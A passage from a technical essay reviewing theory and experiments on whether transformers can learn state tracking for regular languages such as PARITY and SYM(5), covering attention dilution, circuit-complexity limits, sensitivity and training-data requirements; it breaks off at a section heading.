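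This is the idea behind Liu and colleagues' most general result, that a transformer with $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers can reproduce any automaton on strings of length $T$. That is 3 layers for 8 symbols, 5 for 25, 6 for 57 and 10 for 1,000. In each layer, one head reads the segment ending at the current position and another reads the segment just before it, which ends 1 position back in the first layer, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. After the last layer, every position has the result for the string so far. An automaton with five states needs a vector of only 12 numbers at each position.

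*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that two-layer networks without attention need a width that grows exponentially with $k$ to combine $k$ operations in a single step. Combining the operations in a tree of pairs avoids this with about $\log k$ layers, and a recurrent network avoids it with $k$ steps at a constant width. However, the exponential growth applies to networks with a polynomial activation function. With the detectors described above, counting solves PARITY in one step with a width proportional to the input length.

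The tree fails when the string needs more layers than the model has. Three layers that merge segments in pairs cover eight symbols, so after a ninth, the result no longer includes the first. The two-layer GPT in the study by Lu and colleagues could cover only four symbols this way, unless each layer merged more than two segments at a time. Longer strings also need different weights, because attention has to pick out single positions from among more of them.

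The tree doesn't give the network a running state, either. The result is in the last layer, and Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain that shallower layers can't access it when they process later symbols. So when another symbol arrives, the transformer combines stored segments again instead of updating the last answer.

### Answering with a fixed number of layers

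Some automata need even fewer layers than a tree requires. In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a cascade of simple machines can reproduce any finite automaton. Each machine in the cascade reads the input and the states of the machines before it. Liu and colleagues call an automaton solvable if it needs only two kinds of parts, memory units and counters that wrap round. A transformer can handle a memory unit by retrieval and a counter by averaging, each in one layer, so the number of layers depends on the number of parts, not on the length of the string.

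One of their examples is a walker on a ring. Let the ring have three positions, 0, 1 and 2, and let the walker turn round at each 1 and take one step at each 0. Order matters here, since the string 10 leaves the walker at position 2 and 01 leaves it at position 1. This is what happens on 10110100 if the walker starts at position 0, facing forwards:

| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
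| Direction | back | back | forward | back | back | forward | forward | forward |
| Step | – | −1 | – | – | −1 | – | +1 | +1 |
| Position | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A transformer can find the answer without following the walk step by step. The direction depends only on whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so one round of counting finds it at every position at once. A second round adds up the signed steps, −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, and takes the remainder modulo 3. Two rounds are enough for a string of any length, provided the network can decode the larger totals that longer strings produce.

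PARITY is a single counter, and EVEN PAIRS needs only memory. SYM(5) contains a counter modulo 2, but the rest is a group of 60 permutations that no combination of counters and memory units can reproduce.

In the general theorem, the number of layers does not grow with the input length, but it can grow somewhat faster than the square of the number of states, and the bound on the width is doubly exponential in the number of states. Liu and colleagues also build a separate network for each length, whereas *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that one idealised transformer of fixed depth can handle a given solvable automaton at every length. Counting modulo a prime takes eight layers in this construction. If the usual conjecture about circuits holds, such transformers can recognise only the solvable regular languages.

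These idealised models differ from real transformers in two important ways. Their attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and gives none to the rest, and their numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. In the same work, transformers with 275 million parameters trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates lost accuracy on longer ones, even on tasks that need only memory units.

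### What Liu and colleagues' transformers learned

Even when the right weights are proven to exist, training may not find them. To test whether it does, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. The inputs were random strings of length 100, and the models had to give the automaton's state after every symbol. Training used at most 5 million of the more than $10^{30}$ possible strings, so memorising whole strings could not have produced high accuracy on new ones.

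The best of 20 runs reached the following accuracies, averaged over all positions:

| Task | 2 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Walker on a ring of three | 27.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Even permutations of four objects | 35.4% | 82.3% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Even permutations of five objects | 23.1% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
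| All permutations of five objects | 7.9% to 11.8% at 1 to 2 layers | 28.4% | 51.8% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

Transformers can therefore learn computations over the whole history that work on new strings of the training length, including for automata that are not solvable. In theory, if each layer combines results in pairs, seven layers are enough for 100 symbols. But on all permutations of five objects, the best seven-layer model reached 32.8% accuracy, and the models needed about twice the theoretical depth.

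Solvability is also a poor guide to how hard a task is to learn at this length. The even permutations of four objects form a solvable group and those of five do not, yet the models learned the five-object task with fewer layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger group may be easier because its labels give more information about each state.

Many runs fell well short of the best. On parity with two layers, the median run reached 83.0% and the best reached 99.8%. Even with 12 layers, the median was only 86.4%. A single failed training run is therefore weak evidence that a transformer cannot represent the task.

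A model given the state after every symbol gets much more feedback than Lu and colleagues' agents, which received a reward only at the end of the game. Liu and colleagues came closer to that setting by revealing each state only with a certain probability. With few labels, their transformers still did well on parity, but their accuracy fell sharply on permutations of five objects. An LSTM remained accurate on both. Sparse feedback may therefore explain some of the GPT's difficulty with SYM(5), but it does not readily explain its difficulty with PARITY.

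Liu and colleagues trained models on parity strings of length 40 in which each symbol was equally likely to be 0 or 1, then tested them on strings of the same length in which 1s were rarer or more common. Accuracy fell as the proportion of 1s moved away from one half, and it was lower for counts that were rare in training. An unusually large number of 1s should make a string harder for a network that uses a table of counts, but not for an automaton. The results are therefore good evidence for counting, although Liu and colleagues did not trace the full calculation inside the models.

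The failures were worse for low counts than for high ones, which would not be expected if the models were using a simple table of counts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate low counts with early positions, where they usually occur in training. Shifting the position numbers at random during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts, which supports this explanation.

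Accuracy dropped sharply on strings longer than 40, up to 128. Shifting the positions helped here too, because the model had then trained on the position numbers used in the test, but accuracy remained imperfect. Removing the position vectors had a similar effect. Unfamiliar positions therefore explain part of the failure, and unfamiliar counts probably explain some of the rest. The LSTM made no errors in any of these tests.

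### Two algorithms inside trained models

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how transformers calculate state internally. They trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects to give the combined permutation after each one. Most of the experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. The models learned one of two algorithms, and even the order of the training data could change which one they learned.

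The first, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, works like the tree above. The second, the parity-associative algorithm, starts by finding the parity of the whole sequence. A permutation is even or odd depending on how many swaps of two objects it takes to produce it, and the parity of a sequence depends only on how many odd permutations it contains. The model can therefore find the parity by counting in the early layers, which rules out half of the possible answers. It then uses something like a tree to choose among the rest.

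In SYM(5), a 0 cycles all five states, which takes four swaps and is an even permutation, while a 1 cycles four states, which takes three swaps and is odd. The combined permutation is therefore even exactly when the number of 1s is even. The string 10110100 has four 1s, so its permutation is one of the 60 even ones out of 120, and the tree has to compute which.

Li and colleagues used two main tests to distinguish the algorithms. In the first, probing, they trained a simple linear classifier to read the current permutation, or just its parity, from the model's vectors at each layer. With a tree, the number of positions where the permutation is readable should about double with each layer, and both kinds of model roughly followed this pattern. But in models with the parity-associative algorithm, a probe could read parity well before it could read the full permutation, whereas in the others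 parity was unreadable until the last layer, if at all.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the second test intervened in the model's calculation. Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the correct final answer. They ran the model on the altered sequence but, at one layer, replaced the vectors at the first few positions with those from the original sequence. If this brought back the original answer, the information about the first permutation was still in those positions. If it had no effect, the information had already moved to later positions.

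In a model that imitates the automaton one step per layer, information should move one position at a time. In a tree it should move 1, 2, 4 and then 8 positions, and Li and colleagues found this pattern. The parity-associative models also had a middle region where restoring the vectors recovered part of the answer but left the parity wrong, as expected if the parity had already travelled to the end by a separate route. Li and colleagues found early attention heads that focused on the odd permutations in these models, but not in the others.

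They found no evidence that any of the models imitated the process step by step or combined everything in a fixed number of layers, though the latter is possible in theory for three objects. They caution that although each algorithm must produce its pattern, finding the pattern doesn't prove that the model uses exactly that algorithm. For the second part of the parity-associative method, they suspect a fragile mechanism that may itself rely on memorisation.

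Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In the associative models, this length was the same for the parity and the full permutation. In the parity-associative models, it was somewhat longer for the parity. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models did.

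Pythia-160M has 12 layers, enough for a tree of pairs to cover 4,096 permutations, about 40 times the training length. A shortage of layers therefore cannot explain why the models failed so close to that length. Nothing in their training required a tree that reached much further.

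## Why the evidence in one symbol fades as the string grows

Attention may also make transformers fail on longer strings. It computes an average, and one item counts for less in an average of 1,000 items than in an average of 25. But on PARITY, changing one symbol must reverse the answer at every length. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, turned this observation into a lemma, and Lu and colleagues based their argument about longer strings on that lemma.

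### Hahn's lemma

Suppose that every attention score, the product of a query and a key, lies between $-A$ and $A$. A symbol gets the most weight when its own score is $A$ and the scores of the other $n-1$ are all $-A$, so its weight $w$ satisfies

$$w \le \frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}.$$

| Number of positions | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each symbol if all scores are equal | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
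| Largest possible weight, scores between −1 and 1 | 0.235 | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| Largest possible weight, scores between −5 and 5 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.957 |

Now change one symbol. Its value goes from $v$ to $v'$ and its weight from $w$ to $w'$. Let $m$ be the weighted average of all the other values. In the first layer $m$ stays the same, because the other symbols still divide their share of the weight in the same proportions. The output was $(1-w)m + wv$ and is now $(1-w')m + w'v'$, so it has moved by

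$$w'(v'-m) - w(v-m).$$

If no two values are more than a distance $R$ apart, the output can move by at most $(w+w')R$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With scores between −1 and 1 and $R = 1$, this bound is 0.47 at 25 positions, 0.14 at 100 and 0.015 at 1,000.

The feed-forward layer can enlarge the change, but only by a fixed factor. In the next layer, the vector at the changed position may be very different, but it again gets a weight of order $1/n$. The vectors at the other positions have each changed by order $1/n$, and so has their average. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. Because the number of layers is fixed, the factors multiply to a constant that may be large but doesn't depend on $n$, so the total effect on the final output is $O(1/n)$. The one exception is a change to the last symbol, which the residual connection carries directly to the output, but in the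 game that symbol is always #.

A recurrent network has no such limit. Hahn points out that if its hidden state stores the parity of the bits so far, flipping one input bit flips the final state, however many symbols follow.

The last row of the table shows how slowly the limit can take effect. With scores between −5 and 5, one symbol can still have 96% of the weight at 1,000 positions, so the lemma doesn't prevent a head from fetching a single symbol at that length, as EVEN PAIRS requires. Large scores don't help in the same way on PARITY, where the answer depends on every symbol. The weights add up to 1, so a head that gives one symbol more weight has to give the others less.

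### What the lemma implies for rewards

Lu and colleagues apply the lemma to the game in their Theorem 4.6. They consider a regular language and a final symbol for which, at infinitely many lengths, some strings with that ending are in the language and others are not. At each such length, a string in the language can be changed into one outside it, one symbol at a time, without changing the ending. Membership must change at some step, so two strings that differ in a single symbol need opposite answers.

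At the end of the game, the value of "accept" minus the value of "reject" should be 1 for one of these strings and −1 for the other. Assume that the network computes these values as a Lipschitz function of the transformer's output, which means that the values change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the output. Between the two strings, the difference can then change by at most a constant divided by $n$. If a change from 1 to −1 is just possible at length 25, the largest possible change is 0.5 at length 100 and 0.05 at length 1,000. Lu and colleagues conclude that a transformer agent cannot solve the game.

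The theorem applies to every language except those in which, beyond some length, a string's length and last symbol determine whether it belongs. EVEN PAIRS also meets its condition, since half of the strings that end in 0 begin with 0. The theorem therefore can't explain why the GPT did so much better on EVEN PAIRS than on PARITY.

An agent can also earn the full reward without accurate values. If it estimates 0.501 for the right action and 0.499 for the wrong one, it still chooses correctly. Choosing the larger value is not a Lipschitz operation, because a tiny change can switch the choice. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 4.6 does not cover a greedy policy based on Q-values, but their own agents were deep Q-networks, which choose this way. For those agents, the theorem rules out accurate values on long strings but not a perfect return.

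### A transformer that computes PARITY at every length

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that this is possible by constructing a two-layer transformer for PARITY. Its first layer averages the symbols to find the number of 1s as a fraction of the length. The feed-forward layer compares this with each position's number and marks the position that matches the count, which is position 4 for 10110100. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another to even ones, and the sign of the difference between their outputs shows that 4 is even.

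The positions replace the table of counts that a feed-forward layer would otherwise need, so the same weights work at every length. Chiang and Cholak ran the construction on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no errors. But it needs an unusual position code, which includes the position divided by the string's length.

The transformer's confidence fades as the string grows, as Hahn's lemma requires. For a string of $n - 1$ symbols, with $n$ even, the final score favours the right answer by $2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where $c$ sets how strongly the two heads lean. With $c = 1$, the right answer gets a probability of 0.5006 at length 25, 0.50004 at length 99 and 0.5000004 at length 999. An agent that takes the more probable answer earns a return of 1 at all three lengths, while one that samples its answer from these probabilities earns almost exactly 0.5 on average.

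Fading confidence still matters during training, which pushes a deep Q-network's values towards 1 and 0. When the target is 1, an estimate of 0.5006 has a squared error of 0.2494, compared with 0.25 for an uninformed estimate of 0.5. A network could therefore be right about every string and have almost the same training error as one that had learned nothing.

### Two ways to restore the gap

Layer normalisation can enlarge a faint signal. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation,

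$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\varepsilon = 0$, a vector with a very small variance comes out at full size. Chiang and Cholak proved that a transformer with this kind of normalisation can be as confident as we like at any length.

Software always sets $\varepsilon$ above zero, so the lemma applies again. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved a strong version of this in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. With bounded weights and $\varepsilon > 0$, no transformer can keep a fixed margin between its two answers on all long strings unless it gives all strings of the same length the same answer.

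However, this limit may lie far beyond the lengths in any experiment. In their bound, each normalisation can enlarge a change by a factor of up to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, which Chiang and Cholak used in training, that factor is 317 for one layer and about 100,000 for two. A signal that has faded to 1/57 of its size needs a factor of only 57 to restore it. The asymptotic theorems therefore give no reason to expect a transformer to fail at length 57 in particular.

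The second remedy is to let the scores grow. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on FIRST, the strings that begin with a 1. Models trained on short strings often failed on strings of 1,000 symbols, and those trained at length 10 did barely better than guessing. To explain this, they describe a model in which the first symbol's score is $c$ higher than the others', but the others still contribute to the answer. This model is right on every string only if $e^c$ exceeds the string's length, because otherwise the other symbols together can outweigh the first.

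If training leaves a lead just large enough for 25 symbols, such a model gets more than 99.9% of random strings right at length 57, about 79% at length 1,000, and about 60% at length 10,000. Multiplying all the attention scores by $\log n$ solves the problem by giving the first symbol the growing lead that retrieval requires. With this change, Chiang and Cholak's models reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000 for every training length. The change also improved translation of long sentences by a model trained on short ones. PARITY has no single symbol to favour, so the same change doesn't remove the difficulty there.

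### Why training rarely finds a solution for PARITY

Chiang and Cholak tried many settings but could not train a transformer of the same size as their construction to learn PARITY. The construction suggests why. Suppose the weight that produces the count is slightly too large, so that the network calculates 12.5 when there are twelve 1s. It then marks positions 12 and 13 equally, and because one is even and the other odd, they cancel out. This takes an error of about 4% in the weight at length 25 with twelve 1s, but only 0.1% at length 1,000 with 500 1s.

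Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that the problem is not peculiar to this construction. They measure a task by its average sensitivity, the number of symbols in a random string whose reversal would change the answer. Here are the values for the tasks in this section, including MAJORITY, the strings with more 1s than 0s:

| Task | Length 25 | Length 1,000 |
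|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1 | 1 |
| EVEN PAIRS | 2 | 2 |
| MAJORITY | 4 | about 25 |
| SYM(5) | about 4 | about 160 |
| PARITY | 25 | 1,000 |

The figures for SYM(5) follow from its automaton. Reading a 1 instead of a 0 makes a difference only in states 3 and 4, which the automaton occupies about two-fifths of the time. After that, there is roughly a two-fifths chance that one of the two resulting states leads to acceptance. The average sensitivity for a string of length $n$ is therefore about $0.16n$, well below that of PARITY but still proportional to length.

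A transformer with fixed weights needs more amplification from layer normalisation to stay highly sensitive as the string grows. For PARITY, Hahn and Rofin's lower bound on the average squared amplification grows roughly like $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, so it is about four times as high at length 1,000 as at length 25. This amplification depends on certain variances being very close to zero. A small random change to the weights usually increases those variances, so the amplification falls and the network loses its sensitivity.

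Their main theorem expresses this through sharpness, which is the average squared change in the output after a small random change to the weights:

$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\left(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\right)^2.$$

Here $T_\theta(x)$ is the output for string $x$ with weights $\theta$, and $\Delta$ is a random change of size $\rho$. If the right outputs are 1 and −1, then as strings grow longer, the sharpness of any transformer that computes PARITY approaches at least 1 minus a term that is small in wide networks. This holds however small $\rho$ is, as long as the strings are long enough. A network that had lost all information about parity and always output 0 would also have a squared error of 1.

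Even if a perfect solution exists for all lengths, training has to reach it exactly, because a network that is only very close may be accurate at the lengths it trained on and fail on longer strings. Sensitivity explains the difference between PARITY and EVEN PAIRS better than Theorem 4.6 does, because it grows with length on PARITY and stays at 2 on EVEN PAIRS. It predicts the order of difficulty at length 25 less well, since SYM(5) was the GPT's worst language at that length but has about the same average sensitivity as MAJORITY.

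Hahn and Rofin tested the theory on transformers trained separately at each length from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each task and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. For FIRST and MAJORITY, it was orders of magnitude lower and rose little. At length 25, 39 PARITY runs succeeded, and the average loss of those runs fell suddenly at the point where sharpness jumped. Hahn and Rofin left out the runs that failed, so the figure doesn't measure how often training works. But the figure and the results of Liu and colleagues at length 100 both show that transformers can learn PARITY at such lengths, so no theorem guaranteed the GPT's poor returns.

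The theory concerns very long strings and the shape of the loss surface, so it doesn't predict what training will do at a given length. Hahn and Rofin proved it for encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and left open whether it also holds for models like GPT, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

### Results from 2026 on depth and on the share of good weights

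Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, settled how many layers PARITY requires. They proved that a single layer of fixed size has average sensitivity of at most about $\sqrt{n}$ on strings of length $n$, apart from logarithmic factors. Each head's output is a ratio of two sums in which every symbol contributes separately, so a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree determines the answer. In a random string, flipping one symbol changes the sign of such a polynomial at only about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ positions.

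This result applies to the larger output, so it also covers an agent that chooses greedily. Suppose the layer is wrong about a fraction $e$ of the strings of length $n$. Whenever it is right about two neighbouring strings, its answer must change between them, so its average sensitivity is at least $(1-2e)n$. That sensitivity can't exceed about $\sqrt{n}$, so as $n$ grows, $e$ must approach one half, and the return of any such one-layer agent on PARITY tends to 0.5. The one-layer shortcut of Liu and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because its network gets wider as the strings get longer.

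Kozachinskiy and colleagues also built a four-layer transformer that computes PARITY at every length, using ordinary softmax attention without layer normalisation. Like Chiang and Cholak's, it finds the position whose number equals the count of 1s. However, its position codes don't depend on the length of the string, and it works when each position attends only to the past. Hahn's lemma doesn't apply because the position codes, and therefore the scores, grow without limit. One entry of the code is the tenth power of the position, which is about $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ at position 57. The construction proves that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training could find them.

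In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) consider all the settings of a small transformer's weights within fixed bounds, and calculate the fraction that answers every string of length $n$ correctly. Their transformers have one layer of fixed width, with attention scores multiplied by $\log n$. They trained these models on strings of up to 51 symbols and tested them at ten times that length. The INDEX task is to return the symbol at the position specified by the last token.

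| Task | Share of exact solutions | Accuracy at ten times the length | Share with sine and cosine position codes | Accuracy with those codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | constant | 100% | 0 | 55% |
| MAJORITY | $1/(n \log n)$ | 83% | $1/(n^3 \log n)$ | 88% |
| INDEX | $1/n^3$ | 60% | 0 | 50% |
| PARITY | 0 | – | 0 | – |

In the first two columns of results, FIRST and INDEX use the position and its square as the position code, and the counting tasks use no position code. The formulas give the rate at which the share falls, ignoring constant factors.

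FIRST and INDEX both require the network to fetch one symbol. For FIRST, the highest score must always be at the same position, while for INDEX it must be at whichever position the last token specifies, and the effect of small errors in the weights grows with that position and with its square. From length 51 to 510, the share of exact solutions falls about 1,000-fold for INDEX and 16-fold for MAJORITY. When Zhu and Chiang changed the model to remove the error that grows with the square, the share for INDEX fell only in proportion to $1/n$, and accuracy at ten times the training length rose from 60% to 85%.

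For PARITY, the share is exactly zero once $n$ exceeds the number of units in the feed-forward layer by more than one, because a fixed number of units can't reverse the answer at every possible count. The measure doesn't perfectly predict how well trained models do, though. With sine and cosine codes, the share for MAJORITY shrinks faster than without them, but the trained models did slightly better.

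Kövér and colleagues seem to contradict the result on FIRST. They proved that weights which recognise it at all long lengths with a fixed margin have zero volume, even when $\varepsilon = 0$. But their model uses ordinary attention scores, while Zhu and Chiang's scores grow with the length. Kövér and colleagues also found that transformers learn FIRST reliably at moderate lengths, since their theorem applies only to strings that are long enough. The conditions for all these results are easy to confuse:

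| Result | Transformer | Consequence for PARITY |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn | Fixed weights, bounded scores, no unlimited amplification | The gap between the answers shrinks like $1/n$ |
| Chiang and Cholak | Two layers, full attention, codes that depend on the string's length | An exact solution exists |
| Hahn and Rofin | Encoders with layer normalisation, much wider than they are deep | Solutions with a full-sized gap are sharp |
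| Kövér and colleagues | Encoders with layer normalisation and random bounded weights | Almost no weights keep a fixed gap at all long lengths |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | One layer of fixed size, any position code | No solution for all lengths |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | Four layers, position codes that grow | An exact solution exists |
| Zhu and Chiang | One layer of fixed width, scores multiplied by $\log n$ | No exact solution beyond a length set by the width |

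The GPT in the games had two layers, causal attention, and a learned vector for each position. None of the impossibility results in the table shows that it had to fail at the lengths Lu and colleagues tested.

### A separate limit for SYM(5)

Theorem 4.4 in the work of Lu and colleagues comes from the theory of circuits and has nothing to do with fading evidence. A circuit is a network of simple logical gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The theorem uses three classes of problems, each with circuits whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input:

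- AC⁰ has constant depth and uses AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ has AND, OR and NOT gates with a limited number of inputs, but its depth may grow with the logarithm of the length.

Each class includes the one before it. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width whose numbers have $O(\log n)$ bits. SYM(5) is NC¹-complete, so any method for solving it could solve every problem in NC¹ with only a little extra work. If such a transformer could recognise SYM(5) at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Lu and colleagues assume that they differ, so for each combination of fixed depth and polynomial width, these transformers must fail at some length.

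This theorem does cover greedy agents, because it concerns the final answer and not the size of the gap. But failure here means at least one wrong answer, so the theorem allows a return very close to 1. It also depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Lu and colleagues described this question as open in 2024, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* still made its corresponding result conditional on the conjecture in 2026.

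Lu and colleagues add that every regular language is either NC¹-complete or in TC⁰, "more specifically" in AC⁰. The last part is wrong, because PARITY is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰. Majority gates can count the 1s, which puts it in TC⁰, and Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the 1980s that it is outside AC⁰. Of the other two languages in the games, EVEN PAIRS is in AC⁰ and SYM(5) is NC¹-complete. In the same passage, Lu and colleagues also describe it as an open question whether transformers with $O(\log n)$ bits stay within TC⁰, although the proof of Theorem 4.4 relies on the theorem that such transformers do.

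The error doesn't affect either of their theorems, but it hides a further limit on PARITY. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that softmax transformers can compute only functions in AC⁰ if they use the same number of bits per number at every input length. It follows, without any unproven conjecture, that such a transformer can't compute PARITY on all long strings. Real computers do use a fixed number of bits, but $\log_2 n$ is only about 6 at length 57, so 32 bits are more than enough, and this limit doesn't explain the GPT's failure there either.

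### Positions that training never reached

The GPT's untrained position vectors are a more immediate reason that it fails just beyond length 25. Chiang and Cholak note that learned position codes exist only up to some maximum position. Below that maximum, untrained vectors stay close to their random starting values. Each of these vectors becomes part of a symbol's key and value. The key may attract far too much attention or almost none, and the value may add something that later layers wrongly treat as part of the count.

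In the game, the end symbol # also takes up a position. If the training strings had up to 25 binary symbols, # never appeared later than position 26. On a string of 26 symbols it is at position 27, so the query that gathers the evidence for the final answer includes an untrained position vector. On a string of 57 symbols, 32 of the 58 positions are new.

Dilution should reduce accuracy gradually, whereas an unfamiliar position vector can cause errors from the first extra symbol. The two can also act together, because a stray key draws attention away from symbols that already receive less of it.

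The theorems on sensitivity do not address this problem. Hahn and Rofin do not perturb the position vectors, and in their experiments they trained a new model for each length, so no model was tested on unfamiliar positions. The position encoding can matter a great deal even when it is defined for every position. On FIRST, a task where the answer is always the first symbol, Zhu and Chiang found that using sines and cosines instead of the position and its square reduced accuracy on long strings from 100% to 55%.

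## What training finds: separate solutions for separate lengths

Unfamiliar positions can explain why a transformer fails at length 26, but not what it learned at lengths 2 to 25. It may have learned one rule for all 24 lengths or a separate rule for each. Both would give the same answers at those lengths, but a model that learns a single rule should need less data, because training on short strings also helps with long ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues used this difference to compare transformers with recurrent models in more than 200,000 training runs.

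### The smallest training set that works

Most runs used addition modulo $m$, where the model reads a sequence of numbers from 0 to $m-1$ and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by $m$. With $m = 2$ this is PARITY. The modulus went up to 100, and the maximum sequence length ranged from 5 to 30. In a second task, the model combined permutations of five objects, which is the computation behind SYM(5).

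Ebrahimi and colleagues gave the models three kinds of feedback, which would look like this on our string 10110100:

- With the final answer only, the model reads the string and an equals sign, and learns that the answer is 0.
- With a chain of thought, it writes the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 after the equals sign, and can read back each one before writing the next.
- With aligned labels, it gives the same eight parities while it reads, one per symbol, but doesn't get them back as input.

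For each combination of task, length and feedback, they searched for the smallest training set on which at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates with five seeds each) brought the error on held-out strings almost to zero. The held-out strings had the same range of lengths as the training strings, but none appeared in training, so a lookup table would fail. Every run lasted 250,000 steps, and the largest sets had 16 million strings.

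The transformer was of the GPT-2 type and had six layers. Its competitors were a one-layer LSTM and a dense state-space model (Dense-SSM), which multiplies its hidden state by a matrix that depends on the current symbol:

$$h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t-1}$$

On PARITY, a hidden state of two numbers would be enough for this model. The matrix for 0 would leave them unchanged, and the matrix for 1 would swap them.

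### How many strings PARITY takes

These are the smallest sufficient training sets for PARITY when the strings have mixed lengths, from 2 up to the maximum:

| Model and feedback | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | 549 | fails | fails |
| Transformer, chain of thought | 36 | 198 | 744 | 1,000 |
| Transformer, aligned labels | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
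| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| LSTM, chain of thought | 45 | 692 | 13,400 | 37,100 |
| LSTM, aligned labels | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Dense-SSM, final answer only | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |
| Dense-SSM, aligned labels | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When trained only on final answers, the transformer needed 549 strings for lengths up to 10, 15 times as many as for lengths up to 5. Those 549 were only about a quarter of the 2,044 possible strings, and the transformer was also right about the held-out ones, so it had still learned a rule. At lengths up to 20, it failed even when trained on nearly all of the 2.1 million possible strings.

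The GPT of Lu and colleagues also had only the final answer to learn from. A deeper transformer failed with some 2 million strings, which makes it less likely that more episodes would have helped the GPT. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers that learned PARITY at length 25, so "fails" in the table means that 15 runs didn't reach a solution that other runs have reached, perhaps because the minima are so sharp. Ebrahimi and colleagues also stopped searching once the largest set had failed, so in these cases they didn't try smaller sets, which the model would have seen more often in the same number of steps.

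A chain of thought helps the transformer because at each step the model only has to combine the last parity it wrote with one input symbol. Aligned labels contain the same information, but with them the model has to work out every parity from the input alone. The gap gets much wider with more states. For addition modulo 5 at lengths up to 20, the transformer needed 1,700 sequences with a chain of thought and 2 million with aligned labels.

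The recurrent models did best with aligned labels, which specify what the hidden state should contain at each step. With these labels, the Dense-SSM needed only one training string at lengths up to 30. The recurrent models did badly with a chain of thought, because they have to start again from the first symbol after reading the last one. They therefore have to store the whole string, although the task otherwise needs only one bit of memory.

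Whether transformers need more data than other models depends heavily on the feedback they get in training, and also on the number of states. For addition modulo 100 at lengths up to 30, the transformer with a chain of thought needed 19,100 sequences, the LSTM with aligned labels needed 28,500, and the Dense-SSM needed 6,000. When trained on final answers only, no model learned addition modulo 75 or 100, even at length 5.

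*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports a baseline transformer that appears to have literally memorised its training sequences of permutations of three objects, because it fitted them but did not get held-out ones right. On PARITY and counting modulo 6, it reached the training length but no further. Two recurrent models whose update rule depends on the hidden state reached length 1,000 on all three tasks. Li and colleagues got transformers to combine permutations of three objects at length 100, so the memorising here probably comes from too little data and not from a limit of the architecture.

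### Filling the training set with short strings first

In another version of the experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues added strings to the training set in order of length, moving to the next length only after using all the strings of the previous one. The results differed clearly between models.

For PARITY at lengths up to 10, holding out a fifth of the strings leaves about 816 training strings shorter than 10. The transformer needed 824 strings with a chain of thought and 913 with final answers only, so it met the criterion only after its training set had begun to include strings of length 10. The same happened at lengths up to 20, where it needed about a million strings with a chain of thought, roughly the number shorter than 20. For addition modulo 5 at lengths up to 10, it needed 2.4 million, again about the number of sequences shorter than 10.

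The LSTM needed 16 strings for lengths up to 30 with final answers only. A set that small contains no string longer than four symbols.

### The sharing factor

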